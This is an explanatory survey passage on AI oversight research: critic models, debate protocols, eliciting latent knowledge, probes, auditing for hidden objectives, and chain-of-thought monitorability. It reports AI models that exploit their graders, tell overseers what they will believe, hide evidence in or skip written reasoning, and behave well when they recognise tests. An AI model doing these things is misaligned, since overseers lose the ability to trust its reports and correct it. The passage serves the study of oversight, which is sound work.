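William Saunders, who had proposed improbable oversight, later worked on critics at OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models both to write short summaries answering questions about a passage and to criticise such summaries. Because one network learned both tasks, they expected any information it had about a mistake when writing a summary to be available when it criticised that summary.

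"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" asked people to list the flaws in summaries, some of which other people had written to be misleading. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time when they were shown eight AI critiques, compared with 27% without help. The extra complaints weren't noticeably less accurate, since the writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of complaints valid when people had help and 73% when they didn't.

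Critiques also increased the share of the model's ordinary summaries in which people found something wrong, from 54% to 78%, and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but people also found more serious ones.

Saunders and colleagues also compared the flaws a model can detect with those it can describe, which is the part of their work most relevant to informed oversight. The model writes two answers to the same question. In one test, it chooses between them using its own estimate of whether each contains a flaw. In the other, it writes a critique of each answer, and a person chooses based on how serious the valid criticisms are. If the first method picks better answers, the model seems to detect flaws that its critiques leave out.

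On summaries, the first method did better, and its lead stayed roughly constant as the models got larger. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they also got better at recognising flaws. On artificial tasks, models recognised more than they stated for a logic puzzle, but stated more than they recognised for addition and reading comprehension questions.

This doesn't prove that the models were holding back knowledge of specific flaws. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise a careless writer's style and expect a flaw without knowing what it is. Even then, an overseer who sees only the critique doesn't learn that the model expects a flaw. They also note that critiques don't help when a model can't put a problem into words, and that this may be a central difficulty of alignment.

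### Bugs in code

Two years later, OpenAI trained a critic, CriticGPT, on more realistic work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors tested each bug against an existing critic, with instructions to keep those it missed in at least one of three attempts. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT.

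The critic caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For errors that ChatGPT had made on its own, contractors preferred the AI's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time.

The critic also reported more imaginary bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. Longer critiques included more real bugs but also more false ones. A person working with the critic reported fewer imaginary problems than the critic did alone and caught a similar number of bugs. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the length of the critiques but didn't know which balance of real and false bugs would be best for training.

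Both sets of bugs leave out the hardest cases, which are flaws that nobody knew about. Someone had planted each bug in the first set, and a rater had already noticed each one in the second.

Another of their tests comes closer to the problem of hidden flaws. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reread the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated such answers without critiques, the rating fell substantially in 6% of cases. The critiques therefore helped people find real flaws that the first rater had missed. But about three-quarters of the reported problems didn't lower the rating much, so an overseer would spend most of the reviewing time on false or minor complaints.

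McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether training ChatGPT on these improved ratings would make its code better. They warn that a critic may introduce consistent biases, which the model could learn to exploit during training.

### When does a critic help a weaker judge?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested critics in a setting much like the one Christiano described, where the judge's verdict would serve as the reward. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right, with or without a critic's comments. The critic could agree with the solution. The researchers could check every verdict against the correct answer.

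The table shows what happened for five pairs of models. The judge's score averages how well it identified right and wrong solutions.

| Task | Stronger model, judge | Share each solved alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
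| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points |

The first two pairs had almost the same gap in problem-solving ability but benefited differently, so that gap doesn't predict the benefit. The benefit depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this.

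The judges in those two pairs also checked less once a critic had commented. They summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony when they should have tested it. In the successful pairs, the judge could verify something specific, such as an input on which the program failed. The critic helped these judges mainly by stopping them from accepting wrong solutions, which an overseer must avoid so that training doesn't reward hidden flaws.

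A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument did not measurably change the verdicts. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. A computer can check the answers to their tasks, so the same conditions may not be enough for essays or research plans.

### The debate game

A critic can be wrong, so the next step is to let A reply. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AIs, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

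In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, until Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person didn't have to think of either point, but can judge both once somebody has raised them.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues support this claim with an analogy from complexity theory, in which the judge is a fast algorithm and the debaters have unlimited computing power. They say the claim has to be tested in any particular setting.

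A judge working alone can answer only questions that it can solve quickly. If one AI may give it a proof, it can also answer questions in NP, where every "yes" has a short proof. If a second AI may then object, the first AI wins only if its statement survives every possible objection. This lets the judge answer still harder questions, and each further round can add more. If the number of rounds grows moderately with the length of the question and both AIs play perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

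Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle such a question. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion). She also has to say how many are in the lower half of that range, and the judge subtracts to get the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After 40 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does some subtraction and one test instead of a trillion tests.

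The argument works because the judge needs to see only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. But Bob has to know which half is wrong at every step. He can count the primes himself if he has unlimited computing power, but a real critic may know that Alice's total is wrong without being able to locate the error.

### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports what happened when people played both roles on physics questions. The dishonest debaters used many tricks, and the researchers found ways to counter most of them. For example, a debater could say something vague and later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. In a version for AIs, the developers could save a copy of the debater when it made the statement, and the opponent could ask the copy what it meant. The copy wouldn't know which answer would help later.

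They had no way to counter one strategy, which they called an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater builds a long argument that contains a mistake, but neither debater knows where it is.

Their simplest illustration uses the number RSA-2048. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its two prime factors isn't feasible with known methods on ordinary computers. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

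An honest debater can be in a similar position when defending a long, correct argument against an opponent who claims that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge can check 20 of them at random. If exactly one step is wrong, the judge has a 98% chance of missing it. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to have no flaws or one flaw, 20 successful checks would lower the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 49.5%.

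In the RSA case, the honest debater might persuade the judge that the dishonest argument requires an impossible calculation. Barnes and Christiano found the physics arguments harder to tell apart. Their debaters built false arguments by adding one relevant claim after another, each about 50% likely to be true if the main answer were wrong. A long series of such claims could support the wrong answer without giving an opponent an obvious claim to dispute.

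This is a failure of informed oversight because A knows that its conclusion is false and B doesn't, even though A doesn't know where its argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish only what the debaters have enough computing power to verify. If the judge has the resources to get enough steps checked, the debaters might as well write out their whole arguments for a checker to read.

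### Betting on where the mistake is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then has to pick a claim whose probability Bob got wrong and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. She gains more the further off he was, but loses if she gets the direction wrong.

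Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that the number isn't prime, so he says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and gives each a 10% chance of being the false one. Neither of them can find the factor, so Alice will probably pick a range that has none, where Bob's probability is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten again, he will be off by about 1 point on each smaller range. Alice gains very little from these errors, and because her conclusion is false, she loses the reward she would have earned for a correct one.

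The main theorem guarantees that an honest Alice who can answer all of her smaller claims can earn a positive average reward whatever Bob does, because a person judges the final claim and the stakes rise as the debate goes on. It also guarantees that if Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward low. He needs more computing power than she does, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the amount is limited.

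The guarantee for Alice also requires her argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims can't easily overturn the conclusion. If each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ·ε of being wrong, so a small ρ means a stable argument. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. At least 10 of those 40 have to be wrong before the majority disappears, so ρ is 4 for the claim that most of the studies find the drug works. A chain of 1,000 claims that all have to be true has a ρ of 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error in each could be enough to break it.

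Earlier drafts defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false. Three researchers who later joined the project found the error, and the July 2026 revision corrects it.

If an argument isn't stable, Bob can defeat it even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because rejecting good work is safer than rewarding work with a hidden flaw. But a lot of good work could be rejected in subjects such as mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof. A checker avoids the problem for formal proofs, but the problem could also arise in engineering, where many plans rely on a long series of parts that all have to work.

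The bound on Bob's computing power is also high, because it includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims Alice makes at once. For ten claims, that factor is about a billion. A practical method might need much less computing power than the bound allows, but the theorem doesn't show that such a method exists. Alice must also be able to break her knowledge into steps that a person can judge. An expert who recognises a bad bridge design from long experience may have no such steps.

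Debate can also fail if the AIs never learn to debate well. The key assumptions in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* include the absence of obfuscated arguments and a guarantee that debaters will explore strategies that earn a high reward. For example, a critic that never tried accusing a copy of itself would never learn that such accusations earn a high reward.

### How well do judges do?

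The strongest experimental results come from cases where the debaters can see something that the judge can't. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which debate helped judges answer questions about a story they hadn't read, when the debaters could quote from it. When the judge could see everything, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Plagiarism is more like the first case, because B hasn't read the book that contains the source.

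Carro and colleagues ran their own experiments on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, one true and one false. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges began with a wrong general belief about the subject, for example, that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

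Human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, accuracy didn't improve. The debates helped, but guessing would be right half the time, so a reward based on these judgments would be very noisy. Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related subject after the debate. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this change was too uncertain to show that what they learned had carried over.

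AI judges started out much more accurate and didn't reliably benefit. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. The best method tested for weighting and combining several people's votes raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. None of the methods significantly improved the accuracy of groups of AI judges.

AI critics may miss the same flaws because they make similar mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which discusses using AI to do safety research, argues that AIs with the same weights, data and training may make more correlated errors than people do, and that training concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. If five critics each miss a flaw half the time, they will all miss it about 3% of the time if their misses are independent, but they can all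 miss it half the time if they are copies with the same blind spot.

Most of these experiments use debate only to help a judge and don't train the debaters on the verdicts. Carro and colleagues describe two exceptions, both from 2026. Wells and others found that training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and others reported that debate training reduced reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing the intended work) compared with ordinary training on an AI's ratings.

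### Wider gaps in ability

A critic is most useful if it still works when A is far more capable than B. According to Elasky and colleagues, Engels and others tested how the size of this gap affects oversight in 2025, using four games that included debate and a search for deliberately hidden faults in code. They rated players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about ten out of eleven. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but the rate fell in every game as the supervised AI got stronger. They also studied nested oversight, in which each AI supervises a somewhat stronger one, much as in ALBA.

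A very weak judge may do better if the AIs cooperate rather than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which two AIs work through their disagreement step by step and present a consensus. The weakest judge was 6.3% better with this method on average, while two stronger judges were 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A weak judge may find it easier to follow an agreed solution than to choose between two sophisticated arguments. However, agreement is evidence against a hidden flaw only if at least one of the AIs would have objected to the flaw. Two copies of an AI that share a blind spot, or that both gain from concealing a flaw, could agree on a wrong answer.

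### The copied essay and the encrypted message

A critic with access to the library can catch a lot of plagiarism. In Gupta and Pruthi's tests, GPT-4o found the source of 69% of disguised papers when it could search for sources, far more than the one in seven that would make copying not worthwhile in the essay example. If the critic makes a false accusation, A can reply, for instance, that both texts quote the same proverb, and B can check that.

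The critic's failure to find a source is weaker evidence. If 10% of essays are copies and the critic finds 69% of them, an essay that passes still has about a 3% chance of being a copy. That chance will rise if training teaches A to choose sources that the critic can't find. Debating whether the essay is original still requires a search, because A can claim that neither half of the library contains a source, and Bob has to know which half to dispute. But a million books are few enough for a computer to search, unlike the possible factors of RSA-2048.

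A critic that sees only the cat picture is no more able than B to find the encrypted message in it. In theory, debate can settle this case, because a debater with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and show B the message, but a real debater can't. Prover-estimator debate doesn't solve this problem, because its main theorem covers questions where either answer has a proof of manageable length, and there is no such proof that an innocent picture hides no message. To expose the message, a critic would need the private key or a way to see what A did while making the picture.

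## Can the overseer read what the agent knows from its reasoning or its internals?

An overseer can learn some of what an agent knows, for now mostly by reading its written reasoning. This can reveal far more than the agent's actions and outputs alone. But the newest models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and nobody can reliably read that unwritten reasoning from the network's internals.

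Christiano's first idea in 2016 was to use only agents (A) whose computation the overseer (B) could follow, which would have meant much weaker agents. Researchers have since looked for two ways to learn what a capable network knows without weakening it. One is to train the network to answer questions about what it has worked out internally. The other is to read the reasoning that many models now write before they answer.

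### The diamond in the vault

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI protects the diamond by operating many devices in combinations too complicated for people to follow. People can see inside the vault only through a camera.

The AI contains a predictor that takes the video so far and a possible plan, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the forecast looks good, and the AI searches for plans whose forecasts they would like. The search may find a plan that stops a thief, but it may also find one that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. People will approve all of these plans if each forecast shows a diamond on its pedestal.

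The predictor, however, has to distinguish between the plans. To forecast correctly that a camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft, it has to take the tampering into account. Its knowledge of the tampering is latent, meaning that the network uses it but doesn't output it. If people could ask whether the diamond was still there and get an honest "no", they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

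More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to depend on them. They thought a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool every camera, and that it was dangerous to have a powerful AI searching for plans that defeat each new sensor.

### Two reporters that pass the same test

The obvious remedy is to add a second output to the network, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions in words. Developers can train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. For example, they could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. They would then hope the reporter stays honest when a stronger AI runs it.

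Training could produce the kind of reporter Christiano and colleagues want, which they call a direct translator. It finds the part of the predictor's internal state that represents the diamond and puts it into words. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond, then reports whether that location is in the room.

Training could also produce a human simulator, a reporter that works out what a person who saw the plan and the forecast video would believe and gives that as its answer. When a plan fools the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the simulator reports that it is there.

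Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the training data give no reason to prefer the translator. Human labeling mistakes actually favor the simulator. If people label 10,000 answers and get 50 wrong, a perfect translator matches 9,950 of the labels, while a perfect simulator matches all 10,000, including the mistakes.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares this kind of situation to a student taking tests written by a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to give answers that get high marks, even ones the student knows are flawed.

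### What changed after 2016

The comparison with a less intelligent teacher fits the vault example, where the AI may be much stronger than the people overseeing it. It would not have fitted Christiano's original problem, in which the overseer, B, was stronger than the agent, A.

This changes what A would have to tell B. The plagiarising writer only has to name a book for B to check, but the vault's AI might corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless, using a property of transistors based on physics that no person understands. No short clue would let B check that. So Christiano and colleagues ask only for an honest answer to a plain question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and not for an explanation, though a universal overseer wouldn't need to ask even that.

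They count a wrong answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is clearly false, and the model knows it is false. This excludes honest errors, as does the phrase "to the best of A's ability" in the 2016 statement.

The standard also requires that the method use only a little more computation than training the AI without it, since developers would otherwise have an incentive to skip it. The method must work even in the worst case, so a single plausible scenario in which the reporter lies is enough to reject a proposal. Some of the rejected proposals might therefore work well on the networks that developers actually build.

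### Better training data

One proposal is to collect questions that a human simulator would get wrong. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels each example with what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator uses number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer, and training penalises it.

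But the reporter could instead imitate a more thorough observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. That reporter would do as well in training as an honest one but would still miss the transistor attack, because it isn't on any person's list.

The next step is to extend the list with help from AI assistants. They could run experiments, develop theories and teach people what they find, so that human operators could use tricks they would never have thought of alone. Christiano and colleagues generously assume that amplification and debate produce honest and capable assistants, and conclude that these methods still don't solve the problem.

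A network can learn to predict how proteins fold, but training an AI to explain why a particular protein folds as it does may take far more computation. If explaining generally takes much more computation than predicting, people with a limited compute budget will always understand less than the predictor has learned. A reporter that imitates the best-informed person that budget allows will then pass every test they can set, but fail on a trick that person couldn't understand.

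Instead of doing the science themselves, people could also let an automated search choose the changes to their model of the world that most improve their predictions. The search might find a model that predicts the video very well but contains nothing corresponding to "diamond" or "robber", which would leave the operators with no way to label whether the diamond was safe.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

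If the two reporters give the same answers in training, developers could still choose between them by how they work. Training would then minimise

error on the questions + μ·C(reporter),

where C measures some feature that the human simulator should have more of than the translator, and μ sets how much that feature counts. Because both reporters have the same error on correctly labelled questions, the one with the lower C wins.

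Christiano and colleagues considered several choices of C and found a way for the simulator to beat each of them.

| What C penalises | Why the simulator should lose | How it can still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It has to contain a whole model of how people think | Translation may become even more complex as the predictor grows |
| Computing time | It has to reason as a person would for every question | That reasoning may be cheap on the training questions |
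| Use of late stages of the predictor's work | It needs the finished video | It may know early on that people will be fooled |
| Working with many different predictors | It needs only the video, which any predictor supplies | It can answer sensibly for one predictor and give nonsense for the rest |
| Inconsistent answers across situations | It reports tampering only where a person could see it | It can work out which answers will look consistent |

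The penalty on complexity fails when the translator is more complex than the human simulator. Suppose the human simulator always has a complexity of 100 units, and the translator needs 5 units for each layer of concepts between the predictor's picture of the world and ours. With four layers, the translator's complexity is only 20, so the penalty favors it. With more than 20 layers, its complexity exceeds 100 and the penalty favors the human simulator. Physics has a limited number of layers, as Christiano and colleagues admit, but the inner workings of existing networks are already complicated enough that the translator could need to be very complex.

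The penalty on late stages fails more subtly. It is meant to favor the translator, which can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the robber takes the diamond, over the simulator, which has to wait for the end of the video in case some clue gives the robber away. But suppose a careful robber first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he controls the camera, a reporter can be sure that people will believe the diamond is safe, even before it is clear whether he will take it. A reporter that says what the robber wants people to believe can therefore answer sooner than an honest one.

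They thought the penalty on computing time looked more promising than the data proposals. They couldn't rule out a clever set of training questions that would make honest translation reliably faster to compute, and they left this for further research.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then received outside proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes one that would reward answers that vary more, because a simulator gives the same answer whenever the videos look the same, whereas a translator distinguishes a safe diamond from a fake. A reporter could defeat this proposal by randomising some of its answers, which makes them vary without making them honest.

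### Looking for knowledge in real networks

Research on real models has been less demanding than ARC's worst case, and the results are more encouraging. Li and colleagues' honesty training, which is close to the simplest reporter proposal, got a model to reveal secret goals that a pure human simulator would not have revealed. But the model had read those goals in its instructions, so it had nothing difficult to translate.

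Another approach is to train a probe to read the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Anthropic gives the example of a probe that detects when a model is writing insecure code. Probes have an advantage over a judge that sees only the finished code, because activations reflect the model's real computation and the model can't easily control them. But developers often have no real examples of the flaw they fear, so they train the probe on artificial ones, and it may not recognise real ones. Wen and colleagues' probe, for example, didn't generalise from a deliberately sabotaged model to models trained with ordinary RLHF.

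Some probes need no labelled examples at all. Anthropic points to work by Burns and others in 2022, which looks for a pattern in the activations that behaves like truth. Take a question and complete it once with "yes" and once with "no". The probe assigns each version a probability of being true, and training minimises

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. No person has to know the right answer, so human mistakes in the labels are not a problem.

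But people's beliefs are usually consistent too. If the diamond is gone but the vault's camera still shows it, a probe that tracks the truth might give 0.02 to "yes, the diamond is there" and 0.98 to "no". A probe that tracks the network's model of human opinion would give 0.98 and 0.02. Both score 0.0004 on the formula, so the formula doesn't distinguish truth from popular belief, though the method may well find truth in a given network.

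Anthropic ran a test with a known answer in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed the AI systems that score such models would rate highly, whether or not this served the user. The model learned about supposed scoring errors from invented documents, learned to exploit some of them, and then exploited others it had only read about. It closely resembles Christiano's agent because it knew of flaws in its overseer and tailored its work to exploit them.

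Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three identified the hidden objective, using a mixture of interviews, searches of the training data and tools for interpreting activations. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not identify the objective.

So access to a model's internals seems to matter a good deal, although four teams are too few to measure how much. The result is better evidence about searching training data than about reading a model's internals, because the successful teams could search documents that spelled out the objective. No such document exists when a model picks up a bad habit from ordinary ratings. The teams also knew that there was something to find. An overseer scoring thousands of essays would need a check that takes less work, and would have to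 run it on every essay, usually with no reason to suspect that particular one.

### Reasoning in plain view

Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This is much closer to Christiano's original hope than a list of activations is, because B can read it without special tools. If A writes "I'll take the structure from this 1974 book and change the examples", B can identify the source without searching the library.

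A chain of thought differs from the report z in Christiano's proposal because A writes it to do the task, and it wasn't originally meant to inform anybody. That is its main attraction as evidence, for the same reason that a detective may learn more from a suspect's notebook than from an interview.

There is also a technical reason to expect difficult reasoning to show up in a model's written reasoning. Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A model with 100 layers can do only about 100 steps in sequence per token. If a calculation takes 5,000 steps that each depend on the one before, the model has to produce at least 50 tokens along the way and read its intermediate results back from them. This doesn't guarantee that a person could understand the text, but models learn to write from human language and so tend to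 reason in human language.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should preserve their ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. They recommend that developers invest in this monitoring alongside other safety methods, and consider how each training or design decision might affect it. They expect monitoring to miss some misbehaviour, so they don't present it as a complete solution. They worry more that developers could lose the ability to monitor through choices made for other reasons, such as designs that let a model reason in numbers instead of words.

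Penalising visible bad reasoning can teach a model to conceal it, because the reasoning then has to win approval as well as show what the model is doing. The same conflict led Christiano's mixed reward to favour concealed plagiarism. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that graders' scores had put pressure on its models' written reasoning. Mowshowitz's commentary on the report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the exposure as "quite a lot".

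Even without such pressure, a chain of thought can be incomplete or misleading. Anthropic's research recommendations warn that models may systematically misrepresent their reasoning. A model may also leave out steps it finds easy. For example, it might retype a memorised method under new names without any visible reasoning, so B would find no sign of the plagiarism in its chain of thought.

### How much do the chains reveal?

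Measurements published in December 2025 were mostly reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't materially reduce monitorability.

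It also found that when a weak AI monitored a stronger one, giving the monitor more time to think improved its results, and the extra time helped more if the monitor could read the chain of thought. Developers could also get more readable reasoning by using a smaller model and letting it think long enough to match the larger model's ability, though this cost more to run. They could also ask the model follow-up questions and show the monitor the model's reasoning about them.

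The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Jordan Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late 2026 many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

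One of those properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. AISI gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No earlier model that AISI tested had got past problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

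*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and reached a similar figure. It estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that Astra completes 50% of the time without written reasoning. This is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, though it could be from 8 minutes to an hour because Astra solved nearly every task in the set. The same researchers' median forecast, made using data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but Astra got there within months.

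These figures show how much Astra can do when it has to work silently, not that it normally hides 40 minutes of thought. Most of the evidence comes from puzzles and mathematics. But B can rely on the argument from working memory only when a task is too hard for A to do silently. Choosing a source and planning how to disguise it could now be easy enough for A to do that way.

AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones but had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the test can't show how often they would leave things out unprompted.

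OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) measured the same two abilities, reasoning without a written chain and controlling what goes into one, to find what causes them. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training, and models with certain design changes, could do more unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain.

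This result is compatible with the 2025 finding that reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability, because the two studies measured different things. The earlier study tested how well a monitor caught misbehaviour, while the later one tested abilities that would let a model become harder to monitor, which a model might have without using. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies but still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

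The evidence for Astra is more direct. In documentation for the model, quoted by The Stack in September 2026, OpenAI reports that its chain of thought contains less evidence of its misbehaviour. The chains are often shorter and leave out or weaken the evidence that a monitor needs. Korbak and colleagues had warned of this loss about a year before it appeared in this leading model.

### What developers and evaluators conclude

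Developers still rely heavily on reading models' reasoning. OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, its structured arguments that its models are safe to train and use. Korbak, then on OpenAI's technical staff, told his followers in September that he was deeply worried by the decline, because monitoring the chain of thought has "no good substitute now". The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race into unmonitorability. Pachocki also co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and publish how monitorable their models are. In Europe, the code of practice for AI developers calls for them to report this to the EU's AI Office.

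Developers can't yet inspect a network's internals and say with some confidence whether it has hidden aims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore argues indirectly that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across most situations. It draws on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

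That limitation matters because a clean test result is informative only if the test would have found the problem. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw. If the test would expose the flaw 95% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If the model often behaves well when it recognises a test, so that the test would expose the flaw only 60% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 4%.

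In March 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The main disagreement was already about how sensitive the assessment was. METR (2026) doubted that it was as reliable as Anthropic thought, given how often models notice they are being tested.

METR returned to the subject in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards or to training meant to make the models trustworthy.

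For informed oversight, the reason for the verdict matters more than the verdict itself. An overseer who trusts A because A couldn't do much damage hasn't learned what A knows, and this reason for trust weakens as models become more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

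The review was fairly brief. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the models or the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could veto or redact the review. METR reports that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments led to small changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions.
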